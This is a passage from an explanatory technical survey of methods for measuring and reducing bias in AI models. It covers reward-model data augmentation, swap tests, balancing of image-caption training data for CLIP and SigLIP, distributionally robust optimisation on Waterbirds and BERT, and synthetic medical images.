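Scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the original models favored lists about as much as people did and favored flattery less than people did.

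The reward-model examples make overcorrection likely because the answer with the fault always loses, so the model learns to penalize lists even where people find them useful. Gender-swapped copies present both versions of a sentence as equally good, so a model learns that gender makes no difference. Adding the fault to some of the chosen answers as well would have trained the reward model to ignore it. The experiment shows that a developer can change a reward model's preferences with added examples, but it did not test preferences for brands, countries or groups of people.

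### What a swap test measures

Researchers also use swaps to measure bias. They change only the name or group in a text and check whether the model's output changes, as Monaco and colleagues did with brand names on product pages. This test needs no outside reference distribution, but it assumes the two versions differ only in the name or group they mention.

That assumption can be wrong, as Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*. They tested how models judge the tone of sentences about six racial and ethnic groups, inserting a word such as "white" or "Asian" into sentences like one defining a cartoonist as a person who draws cartoons. For each group, they measured how often a model wrongly labelled a positive or neutral sentence as negative, then subtracted the average rate for all the groups.

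In one of the three sets of sentences, most of the ten models fine-tuned for this task made this mistake significantly more often than average when the text said "white". Models that were prompted without fine-tuning gave similar results. Taken at face value, these results mean that the models are prejudiced against white people.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect a different cause. English-language writers often mention a person's race only when the person is not white, so a phrase like "a white cartoonist" is unusual, and models may handle it badly for that reason. Similarly, picture captions mention a mechanic's gender more often when the mechanic is a woman.

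Tests of gender and sexuality also gave odd results for groups whose membership writers usually leave unstated, which supports this explanation. To confirm it, researchers would have to train a model on text that mentions race consistently, which Kohankhaki and colleagues did not do. Alternatively, texts that say "white" may often be about racism or conflict, so the models may have learned a real association between the word and negative writing. In either case, the test measures how models respond to the word "white", which may differ from how they treat white people whose race the text does not mention.

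For the same reason, a model can pass a swap test and still be biased. Suppose it gives "a Black chief executive" and "a white chief executive" equally low scores but gives "a chief executive" a higher one. Swapping "Black" for "white" would reveal no difference. But if most texts about white executives do not mention race, white executives would usually get the higher score. In some of the tests, error rates were similarly high for white and African American text.

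Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest also testing a version that mentions no group. This would reveal the difference in the example, although a sentence about "a chief executive" does not refer only to white people. They prefer real texts where researchers know people's groups from other information, such as how those people identify themselves. But real texts differ in more than the group, so using them loses the main advantage of a swap test.

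### When the answer should change

A swap test also assumes that the right answer is the same for both groups. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the example of software that detects abusive comments. A harmless comment about "black power" may become abusive if a program changes the phrase to "white power", so the software should not treat the two alike.

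In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently. Some have a factual answer. For example, American law on compulsory military service applies to men but not women, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Telling models to avoid bias sometimes made them worse at recognising such differences.

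Swapping genders in training text can teach a model factual errors. For example, a sentence saying that men must register for the draft becomes a false statement about women, and training on the swapped sentence makes the model less accurate about the law. Developers could exclude such sentences, but they would first have to identify every subject on which the facts differ by gender.

Models may recognise more of these differences than their answers suggest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule to apply. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether group membership should matter before answering each question. This gave the best score of the five prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. The score covers only questions whose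 expected answer treats groups differently, so a prompt that made models treat groups differently on every question would also raise it.

The expected answers in that study also depend on values. One question is whether there should be an effort to increase the number of Black Americans who teach at universities and colleges, and the expected answer is yes because they are under-represented. People who oppose affirmative action would disagree even if they accepted the figures.

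## Balancing the images and captions that vision models learn from

Swapping the people in billions of photographs is harder for a program than swapping "he" and "she" in a sentence. Developers of vision models can instead choose which pictures and captions to keep in the training data. Researchers at Google tested this on models that, like CLIP, match pictures with captions. People use such models to sort and search pictures, and developers build them into chatbots that can read images.

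### How a model matches pictures with captions

A CLIP-type model has two parts, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a caption into a list of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results to get a matching score. During training, it matches thousands of pictures to their captions at once, and the training algorithm raises the scores of the true pairs and lowers those of the others. SigLIP, Google's later version, classifies each combination of picture and caption separately as a match or not.

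To classify a picture, a user writes the possible labels as captions and takes the one with the highest score. CLIP turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*p* = exp(*s*/*T*) / Σ exp(*s*/*T*)

where *s* is a caption's score, *T* is a temperature learned in training, and the sum covers all the captions on offer. Suppose a photograph of an empty car scores 0.30 with "man" and 0.25 with "woman", and *T* is 0.05. The model then gives "man" a probability of 73 per cent, although nobody is in the picture.

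A model could learn to associate almost any object slightly more with "man" if captions about men accompany more pictures of cars, tools and other everyday things than captions about women do. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) show that CLIP associates cars, tools and ties with men.

The researchers measure two kinds of bias in a model. Representation bias is the distance between a target and the average probability the model gives a group over many pictures. If the target is 50 per cent and the model gives "man" 80 per cent on average, the bias is 30 percentage points. Association bias is the difference in how strongly the model matches pictures of men and pictures of women with an occupation.

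A model can have either bias without the other. It could favour "man" for images of objects such as cars and teapots, and still match men and women equally well with "engineer". It could also give "man" 50 per cent on average while matching men with "engineer" and women with "nurse".

### Balancing two things at once

The weight formula for a single set of shares can make men and women equally common, but it does not break the link between gender and occupation. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm that does both, called Multi-Modal Moment Matching. It gives each picture and its caption a chance *q* of staying in the data, subject to two constraints:

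|E[*q*(*s* − *π*)]| ≤ *ε*₁

|E[*q*(*s* − *π*)*y*]| ≤ *ε*₂

Here E is the average over all the pairs, *π* is the group's target share, and the two *ε*s are small tolerances. The variable *s* is 1 if a pair shows or mentions the group and 0 if not, and *y* is 1 if the occupation is present and 0 if not. With a target of 50 per cent, the first constraint requires equal numbers of men and women overall, and the second requires equal numbers among, say, the engineers. If both hold, gender and occupation are uncorrelated.

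Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of workers, 800 of men and 200 of women. Half of the men and a fifth of the women are engineers.

| Correction | Male engineers | Other men | Female engineers | Other women | Men's share | Engineers among men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 | 40 | 160 | 80% | 50% / 20% |
| Equal shares only | 100 | 100 | 40 | 160 | 50% | 50% / 20% |
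| No correlation only | 100 | 400 | 40 | 160 | 71% | 20% / 20% |
| Both | 40 | 160 | 40 | 160 | 50% | 20% / 20% |

To satisfy both constraints, the developer keeps every picture of a woman, 40 per cent of the pictures of men who are not engineers and 10 per cent of the pictures of male engineers. The second and third rows show why correcting one bias in the data does not necessarily correct the other. The last row also uses a reference distribution in which engineers are as common among women as among men, whatever the actual workforce looks like.

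With dozens of occupations, nobody can solve this by hand. The algorithm goes through the pairs one at a time and maintains a penalty for each constraint. The penalty grows while the kept data violate the constraint, and it lowers the chance of keeping pairs that add to the violation. Apart from these adjustments, the algorithm holds every pair's chance of selection close to a chosen average. It uses penalties rather than absolute rules because sometimes no selection can satisfy every constraint.

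The example discards 60 per cent of the pictures, but the real algorithm removed only about 10 per cent of the pairs, presumably because most web pictures and captions include no identifiable man or woman.

The researchers used an image classifier to label gender and occupation in the pictures, and a word search to label them in the captions. They balanced the two sets of labels separately, because pooling them can hide a skew. In their example of eight image-caption pairs, gender and occupation are linked in the picture labels and in the caption labels, but not in the pooled labels.

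### Different effects on the two biases

*CLIP the Bias* was the first large test of balancing for this type of model, and developers have since changed both the data and the training methods. The researchers trained over 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-caption pairs from the English part of WebLI, a dataset Google collected from the web. They compared the original data with two balanced versions. One balanced only gender and its links with occupations, while the other also removed the correlations between gender and 42 proxies, objects and settings such as briefcases, helmets and gyms that might connect gender with a job.

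The researchers measured representation bias by showing the models 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard test collection in which few pictures show people, and comparing the probabilities of "man" and "woman". Both balanced versions of the data reduced the bias. Adding proxies helped most in models that used longer lists of numbers and had trained on more data. More training on the original data did not help.

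To measure association bias, the researchers used three collections of pictures of people and tested how strongly the models matched men and women with each occupation. Longer training on the original data made this bias worse. Balancing the data reduced this bias too, but the version with proxies reduced it less than the simpler version.

Proxies such as machines may also need balancing, because balancing occupations alone may leave an indirect link between occupation and gender. Even if half the pilots in the data are women, a cockpit looks like a machine, and machines may appear with men in other pictures. Removing the link between gender and machines should therefore weaken the indirect link. It should also reduce representation bias, because a picture of a machine would then make the model less likely to favour "man".

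But every proxy adds constraints. If the algorithm cannot satisfy them all, it may weaken the link between gender and "helmet" by allowing a stronger one between gender and "pilot". The researchers think this is why proxies made association bias harder to correct. They also warn that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can, in theory, strengthen the remaining links.

The timing of balanced data also affected the two biases differently. Representation bias depended heavily on the last data a model was trained on, even if that data made up only a tenth of its training. A developer could therefore reduce it by fine-tuning a finished model on balanced data, but later training on unbalanced data could bring it back. Association bias changed gradually with the share of training that used balanced data, whether that data came first or last. The researchers therefore recommend using balanced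 data from the start.

They do not explain this difference. One possibility is that a general preference for "man" over "woman" involves only two captions, so a small change to how the model represents those words could correct it for every picture. Links with occupations involve many more words and kinds of picture, so they may take longer to change.

The researchers also trained two SigLIP models on ten times as many examples, after filtering out captions that matched their pictures poorly. They balanced the data, with proxies, for only one of the models. In each trial, the model was shown one man and one woman and chose which of them had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, the gap between how often the model chose each gender fell with balancing from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points in one collection of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 in another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 in pictures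 of everyday scenes. A gap of 29.9 points still means choosing one gender 65 per cent of the time, so most of the association remained.

### Better classification, worse retrieval

Balancing made the CLIP models slightly better at classifying pictures but worse at retrieval (finding the right caption for a picture, or the reverse). It did not measurably affect how well they recognised men and women, so the models do not seem to have become less biased by ignoring gender altogether.

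The results were mixed because balancing changed the subject matter of the training data. It removed about a quarter of the pictures that software labelled "adult". ImageNet mostly tests the recognition of objects and animals, so a model with less training on people can do better on it. By contrast, about 40 per cent of the pictures in COCO, a standard retrieval test, have captions that mention people. The researchers confirmed this explanation by removing pairs with people at random, which produced the same pattern without any balancing. They also tried keeping the pairs and replacing words such as "she" and "gentlemen" with neutral ones, which largely avoided the change in quality.

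Retrieval did not get worse in the SigLIP comparison. The balanced model put the right caption among its top five for 87.1 per cent of COCO pictures, compared with 86.0 per cent for the other model, and its ImageNet accuracy was 77.5 per cent, against 77.0 per cent. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attribute this to the filtered data and the newer design. With only one model of each kind, the small improvements could be chance, but there was no sign of a large drop in performance.

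### The same filter in SigLIP 2

Google then used the filter from *CLIP the Bias* to reduce both kinds of bias in a family of models that it released to the public. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes training the models on WebLI's 10 billion images, with 90 per cent of the pairs from English web pages and the rest from pages in other languages. The table shows representation bias in points, where 0 means no preference and 50 means always choosing the same gender.

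| Parameters in the image part | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 35.6 | 19.4 |
| 303 million | 35.5 | 7.3 |
| 400 million | 33.3 | 7.4 |

The 303-million-parameter SigLIP matched random pictures with men rather than women about 85.5 per cent of the time. Its successor matched random pictures with one gender over the other about 57 per cent of the time.

Besides using the filter, SigLIP 2 also learned to write captions and to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and its data covered more languages. The extra languages alone probably don't explain the improvement, because mSigLIP, an earlier multilingual version, scored 37.3. But without a SigLIP 2 model trained on unfiltered data for comparison, it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the filter.

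The smallest models improved least, perhaps partly because another model selected the examples for their final stage of training. The last data a model is trained on strongly affects its representation bias.

Tschannen and colleagues did not report association bias, an important omission because the earlier study found it harder to correct. A developer can tell from SigLIP 2's low bias score that the model rarely favours "man" for a picture of an object such as a teapot, but not whether it still favours men for "engineer".

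### English captions and poorer households

Balancing men and women in the training data does little to reduce another bias in these models, which recognise household objects less accurately in poorer homes. Researchers measure this with Dollar Street, which has 38,479 pictures of everyday items from homes in 63 countries and records each household's income. In the 303-million-parameter models, the largest gap in accuracy between income groups was 32.0 points for SigLIP and 31.1 for SigLIP 2.

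One cause may be that developers often discard pictures without English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested this by training SigLIP models on image-caption pairs in English only, on pairs from the whole world, and on the worldwide pairs with every caption translated into English. They trained three models of each kind, each on 10 billion pairs.

| Accuracy | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
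|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

English-only filtering lowered accuracy for poorer households, compared with the translated data. The English-only models recognised 29.9 per cent of the objects in homes with incomes under $200 a month and 62.4 per cent in the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points, and accuracy was higher for Africa and South America but lower for North America and Europe.

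Without translation, average accuracy on Dollar Street barely changed. The test labels are in English, and the untranslated worldwide data gave the models less training on English words. Translation let them learn from the additional pictures without this disadvantage. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on pictures of more of the world's homes and streets, rather than from learning more languages. The landmark test fits this explanation, since the English-only models tended to mistake landmarks in other countries for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Tehran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower.

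The table also shows why developers filter. The English-only models did best on ImageNet, the best-known test, which consists mostly of Western pictures. Pouget and colleagues found a partial compromise by training on translated worldwide data first and switching to English pairs near the end. This raised landmark accuracy to over 45.5 per cent without lowering the ImageNet score. Starting with English and switching to worldwide data gave a worse trade-off.

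*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) supports the main result: translated captions raised accuracy on Dollar Street in every income group. Dollar Street has weaknesses, however. All 45 of its Canadian pictures come from one home. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) also notes that most of the dataset's European households are well off and about half of its African ones are poor or lower-middle income, which makes it hard to separate the effects of income and region.

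### Capping common concepts in every language

Discarding foreign captions also leaves out concepts that English speakers rarely photograph. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, describe a model from Meta that keeps captions in all languages and limits how often common concepts appear. It builds on a method that Meta had used for English, which works as follows:

1. Compile a list of about 500,000 concepts from Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of word meanings.
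2. Count how many captions contain each concept.
3. Keep every caption that contains a concept with a count below a threshold *t*.
4. For each more common concept, keep a caption with probability *t* divided by the count.

Meta used a threshold of 170,000 captions per term for its largest English collection. If 1.7 million captions mention cats, each has a 10 per cent chance of being kept for mentioning cats. If 5,000 mention the Milad Tower, all of them are kept, including any that also mention a cat. The threshold therefore reduces the ratio of cats to towers from 340 to 1 to about 34 to 1.

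The same threshold would not suit a language with few captions, because hardly any of its concepts would reach 170,000 matches and the common ones would still dominate. Chuang and colleagues instead set each language's threshold so that concepts below it account for 6 per cent of that language's matches, as in English. In a small test model, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1 per cent with a single threshold to 64.7 per cent, but a model trained only on English reached 67.5 per cent.

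They overcame this disadvantage by using a larger model and more training. English captions made up 44 per cent of the worldwide data, so the researchers trained on 2.3 times as many image-caption pairs to keep the amount of English the same. The larger model reached 81.3 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 80.4 per cent for an English-only version. A smaller model lost accuracy even with the additional training. The trade-off that Pouget and colleagues found can therefore be avoided, but doing so takes considerable computing.

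Chuang and colleagues report significantly better results on tests of cultural diversity, but the improvement was mainly in recognising landmarks. For the same number of training pairs, worldwide data raised landmark accuracy from 52.8 to 65.8 per cent but left Dollar Street accuracy at 37.2 per cent. With the additional training, the two scores rose to 69.0 and 37.9 per cent. The researchers did not break the Dollar Street results down by income, so accuracy could have risen on images from poorer households and fallen on those from richer ones.

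A cap on concepts also does little to change the associations between them, because men's share of the captions about engineers stays about the same when a developer keeps a random sample of those captions. To change that share, the developer would have to combine the cap with something like the Google algorithm.

Developers still use both models, and *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes them in its comparison. More recent evidence suggests that general improvements in image models will not close the income gap. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how well image models handle unfamiliar data, tests models of various designs on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. The models it rated higher were more accurate for all income groups, but the improvement was more points for richer households than for poorer ones.

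Training data also remains geographically uneven. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) uses captions to identify where pictures of common things, such as houses and roads, come from in three widely used collections, and finds large differences between regions. Developers could use these locations to rebalance the data by country. Rebalancing by income would be much harder, because few captions indicate how much the people in a picture earn.

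## Giving small groups more weight in training

A model can be very accurate on average and still fail on a small group, because that group's errors barely change the average. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. They have developed several ways to raise it, and many have tested them on Waterbirds, a set of altered bird photographs.

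### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water. A model has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In the training images, about 95 per cent of each kind appear on the matching background.

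| Group | Training images | Share | Draws of each image per pass, for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.1 |

A model that used only the background would classify about 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95 per cent, but would get every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it heavily rewards a model for learning the background. Researchers call this link between background and bird type a spurious correlation, because the background predicts the answer in the training data without determining it.

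The model can then memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image classifier until it got every training image right. On new images it was 97.3 per cent accurate on average but only 60.0 per cent on the worst group. The average weighted each group by its share of the training data, so misclassifying every waterbird on land would have lowered it by only 1.2 points.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that the model does learn what the birds look like. With the test birds on a plain grey background, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 per cent, close to the 94.7 per cent of a model trained on balanced data. The fault is therefore mostly in the last layer, which combines the features detected by earlier layers into an answer and relies too much on the background.

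### Cutting, repeating and concentrating on the worst group

One remedy is to cut every group to the size of the smallest, which has 56 images. Half the birds of each kind are then on land and half on water, so the background no longer predicts the kind of bird. But this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images and discards 98 per cent of the images of landbirds on land.

Another method is to keep every image and draw the rare ones more often, as in the table's last column. Each image of a waterbird on land is then drawn 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the reweighted set carries about as much information as 650 unweighted images. The model also trains on the same 56 images of waterbirds on land repeatedly, so it may memorise them instead of learning to recognise waterbirds on land.

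Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, does not fix the weights in advance. It looks for the model parameters *θ* that minimise the loss of whichever group is worst:

min over *θ* of max over *g* of *L*<sub>*g*</sub>(*θ*)

Here *L*<sub>*g*</sub> is the average loss in group *g*. Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight and repeat four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw one of its images.
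2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(*η* × loss), where *η* is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the image, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose the four groups start with equal weights, *η* is 0.1, and the loss is 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for each of the others. If each group comes up ten times and the losses stay the same, the first group's weight grows from 25 to 69 per cent. In real training, its loss would fall as the model improved, and another group might then have the highest loss. The weights therefore depend on how badly the model does on each group, not on the group's size.

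DRO stops helping if a model memorises every training image, because every group then has a loss near zero and there is no worst group to concentrate on. On a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men were rare, models trained to recognise blond hair had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 per cent with or without DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by penalising large parameters, which raised DRO's result to 86.7 per cent. On Waterbirds, the same penalty reduced the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent, presumably because the model could no longer memorise the exceptions. DRO with the penalty reached 84.6 per cent.

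### How the remedies compare

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that simple balancing worked nearly as well as DRO. They compared the methods on four datasets, trying 50 combinations of training settings for each. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a method that takes even less computation. They trained a model in the ordinary way, discarded its last layer and trained a new one on a small dataset with equal-sized groups. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) repeated several of these tests in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*.

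| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Ordinary training | Cutting | Repeating | DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | – | 88.0% | 91.4% | – |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% | – |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | – | – | – | 92.9% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9% | – | – | 82.2% | 90.7% |

The results for ordinary training differ by almost 22 points, more than the remedies differ from one another. Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the settings. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, which requires knowing each validation image's group. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Roder and Schweighofer chose by ordinary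 accuracy, which may explain their lower figure for DRO.

The new last layer also had an advantage because it was trained on rare images that the other methods used only to choose settings. Its balanced images came from the validation set, where birds of each kind appear equally often on land and water.

DRO was clearly better on one of the four datasets, MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "never" are a clue to a contradiction. DRO reached 78.0 per cent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 69.6 for repeating, 68.9 for cutting and 67.6 for ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing was too drastic, because these words appear in only a small share of the sentences. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest would leave about 4 per cent of the data, to remove a fairly weak clue.

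They still recommend trying cutting first, because it is fast and its results stay stable in long training. Results from repeating tend to peak early and then get worse. Their best Waterbirds run with repetition stopped after three passes, by which time the model would have trained on each waterbird on land about 64 times and not at all on about a third of the landbirds on land.

### When balancing fails

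Balancing the classes in a dataset can shrink a group that is already small. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested methods that equalise only the classes, because developers often don't know the groups. In the Waterbirds dataset, landbirds are 3.3 times as common as waterbirds. Removing landbirds at random until the classes match leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which lowered worst-group accuracy. Repeating examples from the smaller class made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training on the celebrity photographs and on a set of online comments. Removing some of the larger class and then repeating examples from the smaller one worked best on Waterbirds and the comments.

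Balancing the groups may not be enough if the data contain another misleading clue. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) added coloured noise to images of handwritten digits, so that the colour usually revealed whether the digit was high or low. Balancing the data so that colour no longer tracked high or low digits raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0 to 83.6 per cent. When they added a green cross whose position was also linked to the digit, and again balanced only the colour, the model reached 55.5 per cent. In a third version the colour depended partly on the digit itself, so balancing could not separate the two, and worst-group accuracy was zero.

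Such hidden clues occur in medicine. Kirichenko and colleagues cite models that detected pneumonia partly from metal markers that particular hospitals place in their X-rays. Balancing men and women in the training data would not stop a model from relying on these markers.

Weighting cannot help a group that is missing from the data. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 birds on the wrong background, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4 per cent for ordinary training, 27.6 for DRO and 15.1 for training a new last layer. Their own method creates the missing examples, much as gender-swapping sentences does for text. Software cuts out each bird and pastes it onto another bird's background, which raised worst-group accuracy to 92.2 per cent. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a larger, general model not trained on Waterbirds. It was 86.5 per cent accurate overall and 70.6 per cent on its worst group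 when told to ignore the background, so using a larger and more general model did not avoid the problem entirely.

### RobustDebias and language models

In *Robust Debias* (February 2026), Gandhi, Singh and Hegde applied DRO to stereotypes in language models. They fine-tuned BERT and three related models, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT, to fill in missing words. The main training set had 157,076 sentences about gender, race or religion, built from templates in the HolisticBias collection.

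The method, RobustDebias, uses a small network to sort the sentences into clusters, giving more weight to rarer topics. Training then focuses on the sentences with the largest losses in each cluster. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, using the StereoSet test. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model rates a stereotype as more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it rates a meaningful sentence as more likely than nonsense.

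| Model | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.15 → 52.25 | 83.78 → 85.35 |
| RoBERTa | 65.13 → 54.91 | 89.12 → 89.95 |
| DistilBERT | 59.15 → 53.78 | 85.63 → 87.61 |
| ALBERT | 62.35 → 55.92 | 87.63 → 87.69 |

Gandhi and colleagues repeated the test with two larger mixes of sentences that covered three further topics, such as age or nationality. RobustDebias brought the stereotype score closer to 50 in all 12 combinations of model and mix. The language score fell in only two, both with ALBERT, by about two points. Two other tests gave broadly similar results. On SEAT, which measures how closely a model links groups with traits (0 means no link), BERT's gender bias fell from 0.62 to 0.25. On CrowS-Pairs, another comparison of stereotypes with their opposites, BERT's religion score fell from 64.95 to 50.89. But CrowS-Pairs has known flaws, including sentence pairs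 that don't isolate the stereotype.

The main tables leave out results for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether RobustDebias removed stereotypes the models already had or only avoided adding new ones. The number of runs is also unclear, because the main text describes one fine-tuning run per method while the appendix describes averages over five.

It is also unclear why the method works. In Waterbirds, DRO compares the groups that a model might treat differently. RobustDebias compares clusters of sentences, which may each mention both men and women, so its objective does not directly require the model to treat men and women equally. Plain DRO, with gender, race and religion as its groups, gave BERT a stereotype score of 59.75, slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning did.

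Like the BabyLM results, these findings are weak evidence about current assistants, which are much larger, write answers and go through post-training. Applying DRO to text generation is also difficult because some text is inherently harder to predict. A worst-group objective could give most of the weight to poetry or lists of names, where the loss stays high however well the model has learned. DRO can still work at a larger scale. Gandhi and colleagues cite DoReMi, which uses DRO to choose the mixture of pretraining data, though its purpose is to speed up training, not to reduce stereotyping.

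The closest evidence on assistants comes from models that write chest X-ray reports. *FairLLaVA* (2026) finds that reweighting and repetition narrowed some gaps between patient groups but left others fairly large or made the reports noticeably worse.

### Synthetic scans and new hospitals

Medical collections often contain very few patients from some groups, so shrinking the other groups to match would discard most of the data. Several teams have instead generated synthetic scans. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest CT images and tested them on ten groups defined by sex and age. They adapted Stable Diffusion to produce 40,000 synthetic images, 2,000 for each combination of sex, age group and diagnosis. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient,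 which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance.

| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Balanced subset of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic, together | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Balancing the real images slightly improved results for the worst-performing group but lowered the average, whereas adding synthetic images improved both. With only 500 real images, however, mixing in all 40,000 synthetic ones made the classifier worse, because they differ from real scans and outnumbered them 80 to 1. Training on the synthetic images first allowed later training on the real ones to correct what the classifier had learned.

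The gains may be smaller than they look. The image generator was trained on 62,829 real images, so the result in the last row of the table depends on far more than 585 real images. The classifiers' test images also appear to be among those the generator was trained on, so the synthetic images could help more on this test than they would on new images. Another model's estimates of the synthetic patients' age groups matched the requested ones only 33 to 37 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

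All of these images came from one dataset, so the study cannot show whether the gains would hold at a new hospital. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chest X-rays. The researchers used a generator to produce 565,154 images, including 97,903 of Asian patients, compared with only 2,452 in the real training set. Software discarded images that did not match the requested sex, race or age. The researchers then trained classifiers and tested them on X-rays from the original source, MIMIC-CXR, and from other institutions. Each score is the probability that a classifier ranks a patient with a disease above one without it.

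| Test images | Real only | Real and synthetic together | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.78 |

The improvement in accuracy carried over to the new institutions, where it was larger than at the original one. Moroianu and colleagues also report that the gap between groups in missed diagnoses shrank by 19.3 per cent, with marked improvements for groups defined by combinations of sex, age and race.

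Part of the benefit may come from having more X-rays of any kind, because the comparison model was first trained on everyday photographs, not on an equally large set of unbalanced synthetic X-rays. Ibrahim and colleagues made that comparison for CT images, and balanced synthetic images did better than ones with the original mix of patients. But their balanced set also had equal numbers of healthy and infected patients, so the improvement may not come from balancing sex and age.

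Better generators seem to help further. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compares classifiers trained on its synthetic X-rays with those trained on images from Moroianu and colleagues' generator. The typical gain from using CompDiff's images was positive for all ten sex, race and age groups, on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

Retraining only the last layer has had less success in medicine. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves the model vulnerable to spurious correlations.

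### The levelling-down objection

If a test detects a disease in 90 per cent of men who have it and 80 per cent of women who do, lowering the men's rate to 80 per cent would close the gap without helping any women. Critics call this levelling down. *OxEnsemble* (2025) cites a 2022 comparison by Zhang and others, in which methods for equalising performance in medical imaging reduced it for every group, and warns that this can lead to patient deaths. *FairLLaVA* also shows that a small gap is not enough, because several general-purpose models had small gaps between patient groups but wrote much worse reports overall.

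Worst-group accuracy is a better target than equal accuracy, because making a model worse for men does not raise its accuracy for women. But a change from 90 per cent for men and 80 for women to 81 for both would still count as an improvement, although men lose nine points and women gain one. Similarly, when Sagawa and colleagues put too much emphasis on small groups, their model did better on waterbirds on land but worse on landbirds on land.

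Such losses do not always occur. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), DRO improved diagnosis from chest scans for both sexes compared with a standard method for imbalanced data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.795 to 0.809 for men and from 0.758 to 0.822 for women. The method defined groups by both sex and diagnosis, and included a penalty that kept nearly all the weight from going to one group.

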